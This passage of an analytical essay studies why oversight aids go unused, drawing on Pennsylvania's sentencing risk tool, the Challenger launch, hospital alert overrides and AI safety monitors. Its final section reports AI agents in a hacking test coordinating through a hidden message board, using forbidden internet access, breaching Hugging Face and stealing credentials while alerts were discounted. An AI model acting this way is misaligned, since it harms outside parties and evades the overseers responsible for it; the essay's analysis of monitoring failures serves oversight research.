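Kentucky and New Jersey come closer to holding the tool constant. Both adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a score used to decide whom to release before trial, Kentucky in 2013 and New Jersey a few years later. Kentucky told judges to give written reasons if they set cash bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, and some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". New Jersey gave its judges a framework for getting from the score to a decision, and largely replaced cash bail. The number of people in its jails awaiting trial fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about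 5,000 at the end of 2018. The tool doesn't account for the whole fall, since the rules on bail changed too, but the same score had very different results in the two states, which used different procedures.

### Whether "norms" explains anything

It is circular to say that judges don't use the tool because of a norm against it if the only evidence for the norm is that they don't use the tool. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the norm before the tool arrives and then check whether it predicts who will use the tool.

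This test is not possible in Pennsylvania. The county rates for ordering reports were known before the launch, but almost nobody used the tool, so there were no differences in use to predict.

American courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and every state has a separate justice system for children. Virginia's sentencing tool worked against this tradition. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added nine. Judges disregarded the tool most often when it was harsh on the young, which someone who knew the tradition in 2001 could have predicted. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give an alternative sentence to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The gap in incarceration rates between young and older defendants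 shifted by 4 percentage points against the young, but it would have shifted by 15 if judges had always followed the tool.

This norm is common to the whole legal system, though, while the claim about oversight aids concerns differences between offices. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether the Virginia judges who responded most to the tool differed from the rest in experience, in how severely they sentenced or in how differently they treated Black and white defendants. They found no difference robust enough to report, which is discouraging for the claim. Their measure of each judge's response was noisy, so they could have missed a real link, but they should have had some chance of detecting a strong effect of earlier sentencing habits.

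The effects of incentives can also look like norms. Albright, an economist who studies bail decisions, argues that algorithms change decisions partly by changing the decision maker's incentives. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape received sentences about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame if someone they had treated leniently reoffended, and several judges told them as much. If so, fear of criticism had kept judges from being as lenient as they wanted. Two offices may likewise have different habits only because their staff get blamed for different things.

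### A prediction for oversight aids

Suppose an AI company gives the same safety monitor to ten engineering teams. If local norms decide who uses it, teams that already read their AI agents' logs after every run will open the monitor's alerts, while teams that only looked at logs when something broke will mostly leave the alerts unopened.

The company could test this with little effort if it started a few months before the launch. Until the launch, it would record how many runs each team reviewed and how often someone stopped a run because it looked wrong. Afterwards, it would record what share of alerts each team opened within a day, and what share led to an action or a written reason for doing nothing. The first set of numbers should predict the second.

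The teams need equally reliable alerts, but giving them the same monitor does not guarantee this. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one in 100 of a team's sessions is dangerous, about 48% of its alerts will be correct. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, about 8% will be. The second team might ignore the monitor for good reason, whatever its habits. A fair test would compare teams with similar precision and workloads, or adjust for the differences.

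The strongest evidence against the prediction would be that teams differ in ways their earlier habits do not predict, because "norms" would then be just a name for the behaviour. Other evidence against it would support different explanations. If the variation were mainly within teams, that would suggest individual distrust, and if engineers quickly returned to the monitor once its precision improved, that would suggest they had reasonably ignored a poor tool. Engineers who change teams would provide an especially useful test. If norms are local, a newcomer's rate of opening alerts should move towards the new team's within a few months. If she keeps her old rate, the habit was her own.

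## How changes made to answer objections affect an aid's usefulness

The label that Pennsylvania's judges received had almost nothing on it because the commission had spent years removing what earlier drafts would have shown them. Lawmakers had ordered a tool to measure risk, but all that remained was a prompt to order reports. Settled habits explain why the prompt changed so little, but not why the commission removed the rest of the tool.

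### From the mandate to the vote

The commission began its research soon after the 2010 law and published a first draft in April 2015. *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, opposes the tool but describes the process as remarkably transparent, with 19 public hearings in all. Pruss reports that the commission received over 100 testimonies between 2017 and 2019, nearly all hostile.

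Some early critics objected that the risk scales in the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) were based on arrests. The Defender Association of Philadelphia and other groups argued that year that this would worsen racial bias, and their concern contributed to the switch to convictions, according to New America's *Just How Transparent Can a Criminal Justice Algorithm Be?*. By April 2018 the commission was scoring defendants on past convictions, though it still counted a new arrest as reoffending. The next draft counted a new arrest only if it led to a conviction, and no longer used the defendant's county, which critics saw as a stand-in for race.

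The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's April 2018 draft would still have given judges a great deal of information. It required the court to consider a "Sentence Risk Assessment Summary", a form with the defendant's risk category, the factors behind the score, the reoffending rate at each score and the accuracy of the prediction. Pruss adds that an earlier version showed where the defendant's score fell among those of other offenders. The draft also recommended a pre-sentence report or a fuller assessment for high-risk and low-risk defendants. Pruss treats this focus on reports as a product of negotiation, but the 2010 law had already allowed for it. After the later changes, recommending reports was the tool's only function.

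| Version | What counted as reoffending | What the judge would see |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | A new arrest, or a return to prison for breaking the terms of release | Full risk summary |
| November 2018 | A new arrest that led to a conviction | Full risk summary |
| July 2019 | Same | "RNR Report Recommended" |
| September 2019 (adopted) | Same | "Additional Information Recommended" |

The change of definition did not satisfy the critics. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) describes "wall-to-wall opposition" at a Philadelphia hearing that December. The tool's low-risk predictions were right 85% of the time, but its high-risk predictions were right only 52% of the time, which the head of an interfaith group called "a coin flip". The commission's answer to the earlier criticism had probably made this one easier to make. Everyone who met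 the new definition of reoffending had also been arrested again, so the change could lower the share of any group counted as reoffending but not raise it, and the same high-risk predictions would have looked more accurate under the old definition.

### The Carnegie Mellon review

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing requested the Carnegie Mellon students' review in December 2018 and received it the following May, with four recommendations. It accepted two of them and printed its answers in the July 2019 proposal.

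The commission dropped a separate scale for crimes against a person. High-risk predictions on that scale had been right only 18% of the time, according to New America, and the commission had already stopped using them. It also raised the threshold for high risk, which cut the high-risk group from about 16% of offenders to under 5%. It was reluctant to do this because the old threshold, one standard deviation above the average score, gave it a statistical rule that it liked for keeping politics out of the choice. Raising the threshold also reduced the number of defendants with a recommendation for more information.

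The commission refused to remove gender, although the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Pennsylvania had called its use unconstitutional. Without gender, the share of women in the low-risk band would have fallen from 30.5% to 17.3%, and the share in the high-risk band would have risen from 7.9% to 14.0%. Men's results would have stayed the same.

The commission also refused to limit the tool to low-risk defendants, which the students had advised because of errors in the high-risk band. It replied that the students had ignored a second measure, the share of actual reoffenders rated high risk, which was 77%. The commission's figures come from a table that splits 45,852 offenders into two nearly equal groups, low and high. The students' error rates are very close to the table's. If the students used the same split, the "coin flip" describes everyone in the upper half of the scores, and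 the much smaller group the tool would have flagged as high risk probably reoffended more often.

This refusal may have been the most costly of the four decisions. If only low-risk defendants had received a label, judges would have known what it meant without seeing a score, and no defendant would have carried a high-risk mark. The label would also have served the law's original purpose of finding people who could safely avoid prison. Instead, the commission argued that high-risk predictions were worth keeping especially because judges would no longer see them as such. (Judges might have ignored a low-risk label too, given their habits, but they could not have misread it.)

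### What the judges lost

The Pennsylvania Bar Association proposed hiding the results from judges. Its delegates voted unanimously against the tool, but the association described a version that might do some good. Probation offices would write reports on their own initiative, and nobody would tell the judge the defendant's score. The judge would not need it, because the report would arrive anyway. The commission chose to hide the score but left it to judges to order the reports. It could remove the score from the form by itself, but automatic reports would have required an amendment to the state's rules of criminal procedure.

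Mark Bergstrom, the commission's executive director, explained in WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* that critics had told him showing the classification "leads to labeling" and might influence the judge too much.

The July 2019 draft at least specified that judges should obtain an RNR (risk, needs and responsivity) report, which covers the problems behind a person's offending and the treatment likely to suit them. Probation offices would have prepared it with whatever assessment their county already used. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that testified jointly with a centre at New York University's law school, objected that counties mostly used these assessments to set probation officers' caseloads, and that Philadelphia's reportedly used a person's zip code. The commission dropped the county assessments before the vote and changed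 "RNR Report" on the label to "Additional Information".

That last change removed information that many judges did not already have. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the commission had found that ordinary pre-sentence reports "rarely included information on criminogenic needs or responsivity". Judges could still request such information under the adopted rule, but in practice "additional information" typically meant the kind of report they already knew.

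The commission made each removal to answer a critic, but some of the judges Pruss interviewed later asked for what it had removed. Some wanted to know how the tool reached its result, which the summary would have shown them, and others wanted an RNR assessment. "It would be better if they said high, moderate, or low," one said. Judges also cared more about whether a defendant was moving towards violence than about reoffending in general, and the scale for crimes against a person, though poor, had been the only part of the tool that dealt with violence separately. These requests show that the commission's concessions took out information some judges wanted, but they are weak evidence that judges would have used a fuller tool, because asking for information in an interview takes little effort.

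### A success for the activists

Many critics thought a risk score would do harm if judges used it, so they saw a weaker tool as an improvement. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser, told the news site Technical.ly the day after the vote that the result was disappointing but that the tool would be "considerably less damaging" than the original. The ACLU of Pennsylvania told its members that the adopted version was "far better than the earlier versions", but promised to keep opposing such policies.

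If judges would have used a visible high-risk score to lengthen sentences, the activists prevented harm. But Sassaman also expected the new version to bring "real investigation into the humanity of the person at sentencing", which depended on judges ordering reports, and they did not.

The concessions won the commission little goodwill. The two commissioners who voted against the tool, Senator Sharif Street (2019) and Representative Joanna McClinton, promised to push for repeal of the mandate. The essay published in The Regulatory Review after the launch still objected that the tool gives judges the defendant's risk classification, although the commission had removed that feature.

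The changes gave probation officers less than they gave activists. The officers' association called the plan "an unnecessary burden", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania's proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say* (2019). In its July 2019 proposal, the commission asked the public whether the launch should depend on funding for pre-sentence reports. The AI Now Institute answered that it should, and warned that a failure to fund the reports fully "virtually ensures" that nobody would complete them. The commission went ahead without the money. It dropped the county assessments, which spared the officers one task, but they would still have had to write any extra pre-sentence reports.

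The commission probably treated the two groups differently because it could delete a score at no cost but could not easily find money for probation departments across the state. An organisation under pressure will tend to make the concessions that cost it least, and removing information from a screen or a form costs very little.

### Why objectors and users want different things

One probation officer told Pruss that the commission was "trying to make certain groups happy". This is a problem because the people who can block an aid often don't have to use it. Opponents of the tool could testify, lobby legislators and threaten a lawsuit, but had to do so before the vote, while a judge who thought the tool useless could keep quiet and ignore it later.

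A judge chaired the commission, and the law gave the state trial judges' association an opportunity to testify at the hearings. But judges had much less reason to testify than defendants did, because a useless label wastes a few seconds of a judge's time per case, while a defendant may fear extra years in prison. The only witness at the Harrisburg hearing in August 2019 was a county's chief public defender.

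Suppose the aid's detail can be treated as a single quantity, that objectors will accept at most *A* units of it, and that users need at least *U* before the aid is worth their time. If *A* is at least as large as *U*, some version satisfies both groups. Otherwise, the organisation has to choose between having no aid and having one that is not worth its users' time.

A mandate removes the option of adopting no tool. Stewart Greenleaf, the former senator behind the 2010 law, urged the commission to adopt a tool only if it would significantly reduce incarceration and racial disparities, but the law required one. Street told The Philadelphia Inquirer that after nine years some commissioners were tired of the subject. The vote also came in the commission's last session before lawmakers replaced three of its eleven members. These conditions favoured adopting a tool even though few people wanted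 it.

But an aid's detail can vary in more than one way, and some changes can please both objectors and users. Greater accuracy, for example, gives objectors less to fear and also gives users more reason to consult the aid.

### Removing information and removing false alarms

The commission removed information from the tool when it hid the score. It also removed false alarms by raising the threshold for high risk. This second change should have made the tool more useful, but judges could not benefit from more accurate high-risk predictions because the same label also covered low-risk defendants.

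Removing false alarms can make a large difference when the people who read an aid's output have little time. Suppose an AI company's agents run 100,000 sessions a week, of which 20 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 50 alerts. Engineers complain that the safety monitor flags too much, and the company considers a stricter setting. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
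|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 50 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 17% |
| Harmful sessions found in 50 random reviews | about 0.4 | about 8 |
| Harmful sessions never flagged | 2 | 10 |

Under the sensitive setting, reviewers who pick 50 of the 2,018 alerts at random will find about 0.4 harmful sessions on average (50 × 18/2,018). Under the stricter setting, they will find about 8 (50 × 10/60). The company therefore finds roughly 19 times as many harmful sessions under the stricter setting, even though the monitor flags only 10 rather than 18. The gap may be larger in practice, because a reviewer who finds a harmful session only once every two weeks or so is likely to stop reading carefully.

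Under the stricter setting, ten harmful sessions a week never produce an alert, so reviewers have no alerts for them to go back to after an incident. These may be the sessions in which an agent hid its actions best. The stricter setting is also better only while reviewers are scarce. If they could read about 1,120 alerts a week, they would find ten harmful sessions under the sensitive setting, which is the most they could find under the stricter one.

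All this assumes reviewers choose alerts at random. If each alert comes with a score for how suspicious the session looks, they can start with the highest. If the two settings are different cut-offs on that score, the top 60 alerts under the sensitive setting are the same 60 that the stricter one would produce. Reviewers who read from the top would find about eight harmful sessions, and the company would still have the other alerts for later use.

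Hiding the score therefore makes false alarms much more harmful. If a company takes the score off its alerts because some teams dislike how it makes them look, its reviewers are back to choosing alerts at random. The company may then have to adopt the stricter setting to make the alerts usable, in which case a change that seemed to affect only the display would lead it to miss eight more harmful sessions a week.

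### A prediction about contested oversight aids

When people who can block an oversight aid object to it, the aid will tend to survive but lose the detail or force that a decision maker would need. A risk score might become a label, or an automatic halt might become a suggestion to consider halting. Force can partly make up for missing detail. Virginia's tick in a box was nearly as brief as Pennsylvania's label, but it recommended a sentence, and it changed some sentences.

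The effect should be strongest where a law or public promise obliges the organisation to have the aid, because the organisation then cannot abandon it. New York City's bias audit law for hiring software and AI companies' revised safety frameworks are two places to look for the effect.

A researcher testing the prediction would need successive versions of an aid, a record of who asked for each change, and figures on use before and after. Pennsylvania has the first two but lacks the usage figures, because no court used the earlier drafts. An AI company could run a much better test by showing the full output to a random half of its reviewers and the reduced output to the rest. If both groups acted on the same share of correct alerts, the lost detail would not explain why the aid goes unused.

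The prediction would also fail if organisations usually withdrew contested aids, or if they usually kept the detail and won over objectors in another way, such as by improving accuracy or restricting who could see the output. A rise in use after the changes would count against the prediction only if the changes had removed information or force from the aid. If they had removed false alarms, we should expect a rise, so the researcher has to classify the changes before looking at the figures on use.

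## How information fails to reach the people who decide

An aid can keep all its detail and still have no effect if the decision maker doesn't know it exists or misreads its output. The output may also go to someone who understands it but cannot act on it, or to someone who could act but lacks the background to see why it matters. Training can correct ignorance and misreading, but it cannot give a junior reviewer the power to stop a project.

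### What Pennsylvania's judges knew

The Pennsylvania commission promised judges and practitioners six months of training from January 2020 on how to use the tool and what its recommendation was for, but the pandemic arrived in March. When Pruss did her interviews, one judge still did not know how the recommendation was supposed to arrive, and wondered whether it came by email or some other way: "A news blog? A winter weather alert?" The recommendation was on the guideline form that judges already received at sentencing, but several of them asked Pruss to show them where.

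Some judges thought the tool showed them risk scores, or that it covered drink-driving cases. Others thought they had to do something to generate the result, although the software generated it automatically. A judge who believed this would have had no reason to look for the label on a form she already had.

The pandemic explains only part of this. One judge spoke to Pruss while attending an online training session in the background. A chief probation officer told her that the department had done little to teach judges to read the risk assessments already in its reports, and that the same was probably true across the state. Pruss adds that other researchers found judges in Virginia poorly informed too, although Virginia had introduced its tool in 2002. Virginia's tool still changed some sentences, perhaps because judges can follow a ticked box without understanding risk assessment.

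Not using the tool probably caused some of the ignorance in Pennsylvania, rather than resulting from it. The commission could have distinguished the two effects by training a random half of the judges first and comparing how many reports each half ordered.

### The Challenger launch

We can learn little from the Pennsylvania case about warnings that go to the wrong person, because the judge who received the label also passed the sentence. The best-known study of that problem concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised the American space agency, NASA, not to launch in such cold weather. A presidential commission blamed managers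 who had put the schedule first and broken rules about informing their superiors.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view. She then examined the three most controversial of the supposed rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed them (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction, which the commission took to mean that he ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document issued after an extra engineering review. Vaughan went on to study the history of the boosters, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews.

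Her phrase "normalisation of deviance" describes how a group comes to accept as normal something it first saw as a sign of danger. Her evidence is a pattern that recurred in decisions about the boosters between 1977 and 1985. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that recommended flying.

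The warning signs before the Challenger accident were harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explains that the worst joint damage before the accident came in January 1985, after three nights at about 20°F (−7°C). Engineers suspected the cold, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return and did not hurry to collect temperature data. By mid-1985 every flight was coming back with damage, and the engineers took this as proof that they understood the joint.

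Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, describes how hierarchy and the division of work keep people from grasping a danger even though nobody is hiding it. Her main evidence is NASA's four-level review before each launch. Engineers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packs of charts. By the top level, the case had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the contradictory data. NASA's outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and depended on its engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

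Familiar language also weakened warnings. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a memo. But "catastrophe" was an official NASA category that included over 700 shuttle parts, so managers who read the memo saw a routine classification.

The final decision came in a telephone conference between 34 people in three places. Thiokol's engineers recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F (12°C), but their hurried charts also showed problems at 75°F (24°C), and NASA managers attacked the analysis. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer, and four of their managers reversed the recommendation. When they returned, a NASA manager asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. NASA's senior decision maker on the call had been listing people to phone to cancel the launch, but the engineers didn't know this, and neither he nor the other NASA staff knew that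 the engineers still objected.

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan excuses people who made choices. The mid-level managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known, though after seven deaths they had an obvious motive to say so. Allinson does not accept the defence that the rules did not require the mid-level managers to report the dispute. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, is more sympathetic to Vaughan but finds a related gap in her evidence. Her claim that nobody behaved badly often rests on showing that everyone followed the rules, which he says "tends to assume what needs to be proven".

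The remedy depends on which account is right. A duty to report serious concerns might have saved the crew if managers knowingly kept the warning to themselves, but if they sincerely thought the risk acceptable, they would have seen nothing serious to report. On both accounts, news of the disagreement about the risk did not reach NASA's leaders.

### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Challenger is a single case, which people studied because it ended in disaster. Nobody spent years researching the warnings that NASA was right to dismiss. Hospital software gives a better idea of how often people dismiss warnings and whether they are right to, because it produces millions of prescription alerts, most of which are not followed by harm.

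*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* analyses 51 million alert events at one institution in the first half of 2023, most of which did not interrupt anyone. The institution had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, which are pop-ups that demand a response, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time.

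The software records that a staff member dismissed an alert, but not whether they considered it first. These figures therefore combine reasoned overrides with non-use, and do not show how much staff neglected the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several good reasons to override an alert, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision.

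Doctors are also right to dismiss many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among those, 172 of the overrides (86%) dismissed an irrelevant one. Likewise, at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant, so a low override rate would not have shown good judgement either. The study deliberately sampled types of alert that doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably more relevant than this.

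Doctors may also know something that the software does not take into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 96% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. Whether or not they were right, the difference is too large to have come from doctors who ignored the alerts altogether.

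Other overrides are dangerous. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports on two Saudi hospitals where the software generated more than three alerts for every drug ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. In a sample that researchers assessed, the alerts staff most often overrode wrongly were about drug allergies, which can kill. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a likely mechanism, in which false alarms make overriding a habit and clinicians then miss true alarms.

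Someone has to examine the cases to tell good overrides from bad ones. Reviewers for *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* judged 300 overrides against set criteria, without knowing how often each doctor overrode alerts. An AI company could do the same with a sample of the monitor alerts that its engineers dismissed.

Sending fewer alerts seems to help. The review of shared decision support describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. If the redesign kept the four or so alerts per admission that mattered, their share of the total would have risen from a twelfth to a third. This evidence comes from one centre, and *Integrating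 clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* says that other remedies, such as ranking alerts by severity or making doctors justify an override, have also shown promise only in single-site studies.

Interrupting people is less promising. A pop-up puts an alert in front of someone, but staff at the institution with 51 million alert events still overrode most of its pop-ups. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. Staff therefore spent an average of less than five seconds on each one, which is enough time to recognise a familiar message but hardly enough to reconsider a prescription.

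### How far the evidence extends to AI developers

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind earlier disasters. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) identify four mechanisms in the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate at leading AI companies.

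Their history is well documented, but their evidence from AI companies is thin, particularly on structural secrecy. They cite safety researchers who resigned publicly and complained that their companies put products first. This suggests that leaders heard the concerns and went ahead anyway, which is commercial pressure rather than secrecy. They also cite two works to suggest that the findings of red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, may lack the authority to change anything, but both are papers on how to do red-teaming.

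Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence and that "consistency is not proof". The resignations and the repeated revisions of company safety policies would also fit organisations that are learning. They propose tracking the revisions over time to see whether they follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest that the company is normalising deviance. This is a good test of normalisation, but it cannot detect structural secrecy, because a published policy does not show which warnings reached whom.

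Deviance is also harder to identify at an AI company than at NASA. NASA's engineers had predicted no O-ring damage, so the first damage clearly departed from what they expected. With an AI model, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is an anomaly. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more dangerous, which is plausible, but it also makes drift harder to demonstrate.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations with a culture of "no bad news". At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own model showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The paper's closest example to AI oversight is Meta. According to former employee Frances Haugen, the company ignored its own researchers' findings that Instagram's algorithm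 harmed teenage girls. The paper also asserts that safety reviews of AI systems lack veto power, but gives no case of an AI developer overruling one.

Security specialists were already making a similar argument. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Willison worries that nobody will take the problem seriously until it causes a loss big enough to make headlines. This argument also relies on an analogy with NASA, although the analogy is reasonable.

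### Where warnings about AI should stop

If information travels through AI companies as it did through NASA, the people closest to an AI system will notice signs of danger, but most of their warnings won't reach anyone who can halt the work. Each manager along the way will pass on a shorter account with fewer of the original doubts.

The last step, from specialists to leadership, may be the hardest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules, under which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". Specialists who are convinced by a warning may therefore still have to persuade someone who knows less about the subject and has more reason to care about the release date.

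Some filtering is necessary, because an executive who received every alert would soon be like a doctor who gets 48 alerts per patient. A fair test would count only the warnings that the first reviewer judged serious, and measure what share reached someone with the power to halt the work in time. A company could also plant realistic warnings and record where each one stopped. Executives who received one should then have to explain what the reviewer was afraid of, to show that the substance of the warning had reached them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine how developers respond to incidents and how clearly they assign responsibility, and these auditors could run this test.

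The prediction would be wrong if most serious warnings reached someone who could halt the work, even if that person let it continue. Commercial pressure or a considered override would then explain why the work went on. The prediction would also be wrong if the first reviewers usually missed the signs, or if they had the power to stop the work and used it. One case already counts against it, because the two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring got their warning to executives, who understood it well enough to argue back.

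## Safety monitor alerts inside AI developers

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach describes in unusual detail how its staff handled warnings about the company's own models. Staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the breach. They investigated at least two of them, but the models still broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Eight weeks of signals

The models were running as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Around 26 May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe what the team did next.

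On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack computer systems. They found the agents in the test were using a shared software service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again.

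The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's timeline lists no alert about the break-in. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

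| Date | Signal | Response | Weak step |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff saw agents' messages and forbidden internet access | Not published | Unknown |
| 27 June | Monitoring alert | Staff investigated and let the test run | Understanding or acting |
| 5 July | Monitoring alert after an outage | Staff repaired the service, then resumed evaluations | Understanding |
| 11–13 July | No alert about the breach | None | Producing a warning |
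| 19 July | Monitoring alert about OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests that day | Speed |

Even the successful response on 19 July was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Before then, at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

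Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". This is a fair summary, but it combines failures that need different remedies. Better detection would have helped during the breach, whereas on 27 June detection had already worked.

### An alert that staff read and judged

OpenAI's responders read the June alert, investigated it and found the cause, and the on-call staff made a decision. This is much closer to an override than to the non-use in Pennsylvania, where judges ignored the label. There is no sign, however, that the tool recommended stopping the test.

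The on-call staff may have understood the danger and accepted it, in which case OpenAI needs a stricter rule about when to stop. Or they may have understood what the agents were doing without seeing what it implied about the models. OpenAI would then need someone with different expertise to look at such alerts.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. A note from 27 June, like those Virginia's pretrial officers must write, would probably explain them. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so the reasons may still become public.

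The staff had one good reason to be relaxed at first. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour could mean that the test was working. Suppose, using invented rates, that one run in 1,000 is a real escape and the tool flags 90% of escapes. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless runs in ordinary work, about 47% of its alerts there will be correct. If it flags 20% of harmless runs in a hacking test, only about 0.4% of its alerts will be correct. Someone who knew only that an alert came from the hacking test would have reason to treat it as a false alarm.

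But the responders had also confirmed that agents were communicating with one another and moving through the network. Neither activity was part of the task, because the test was meant to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness by itself. Although a low rate of correct alerts is a reason not to investigate every alert, it is a poor reason to disregard what an investigation has found.

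No outside investigator has reported on this decision. At OpenAI's request, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident in a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to cover only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The May sighting, the June alert and the first repairs all came earlier, so the public account of them depends on OpenAI, which made the decisions.

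### What the leaders did not know

The prediction about information fits the incident best. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. OpenAI says that eight days later, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This could have happened without anyone hiding information, which is what Vaughan means by structural secrecy.

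The leaders saw a compromised server, so they closed the hole and replaced the credentials, as a security team should. If they had known that agents were helping one another get round restrictions, they might also have asked why the models did this and whether the models would do it again. The main model behind the breach had trained while agents had the message board and internet access, and rebuilding the server wiped the messages but could not remove anything the model had learned.

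The alerts also went to people with only part of the relevant expertise. OpenAI now says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training. OpenAI staff seem to have read coordination among agents as a routine security problem, much as NASA managers read "catastrophe" as a routine classification.

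A serious objection to blaming the flow of information is that the people who knew let the work continue. The team in May saw the agents' messages and the forbidden internet access, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the team stopped anything. The June responders also knew about the message board. If the leaders had received the same facts, they might have made the same decision.

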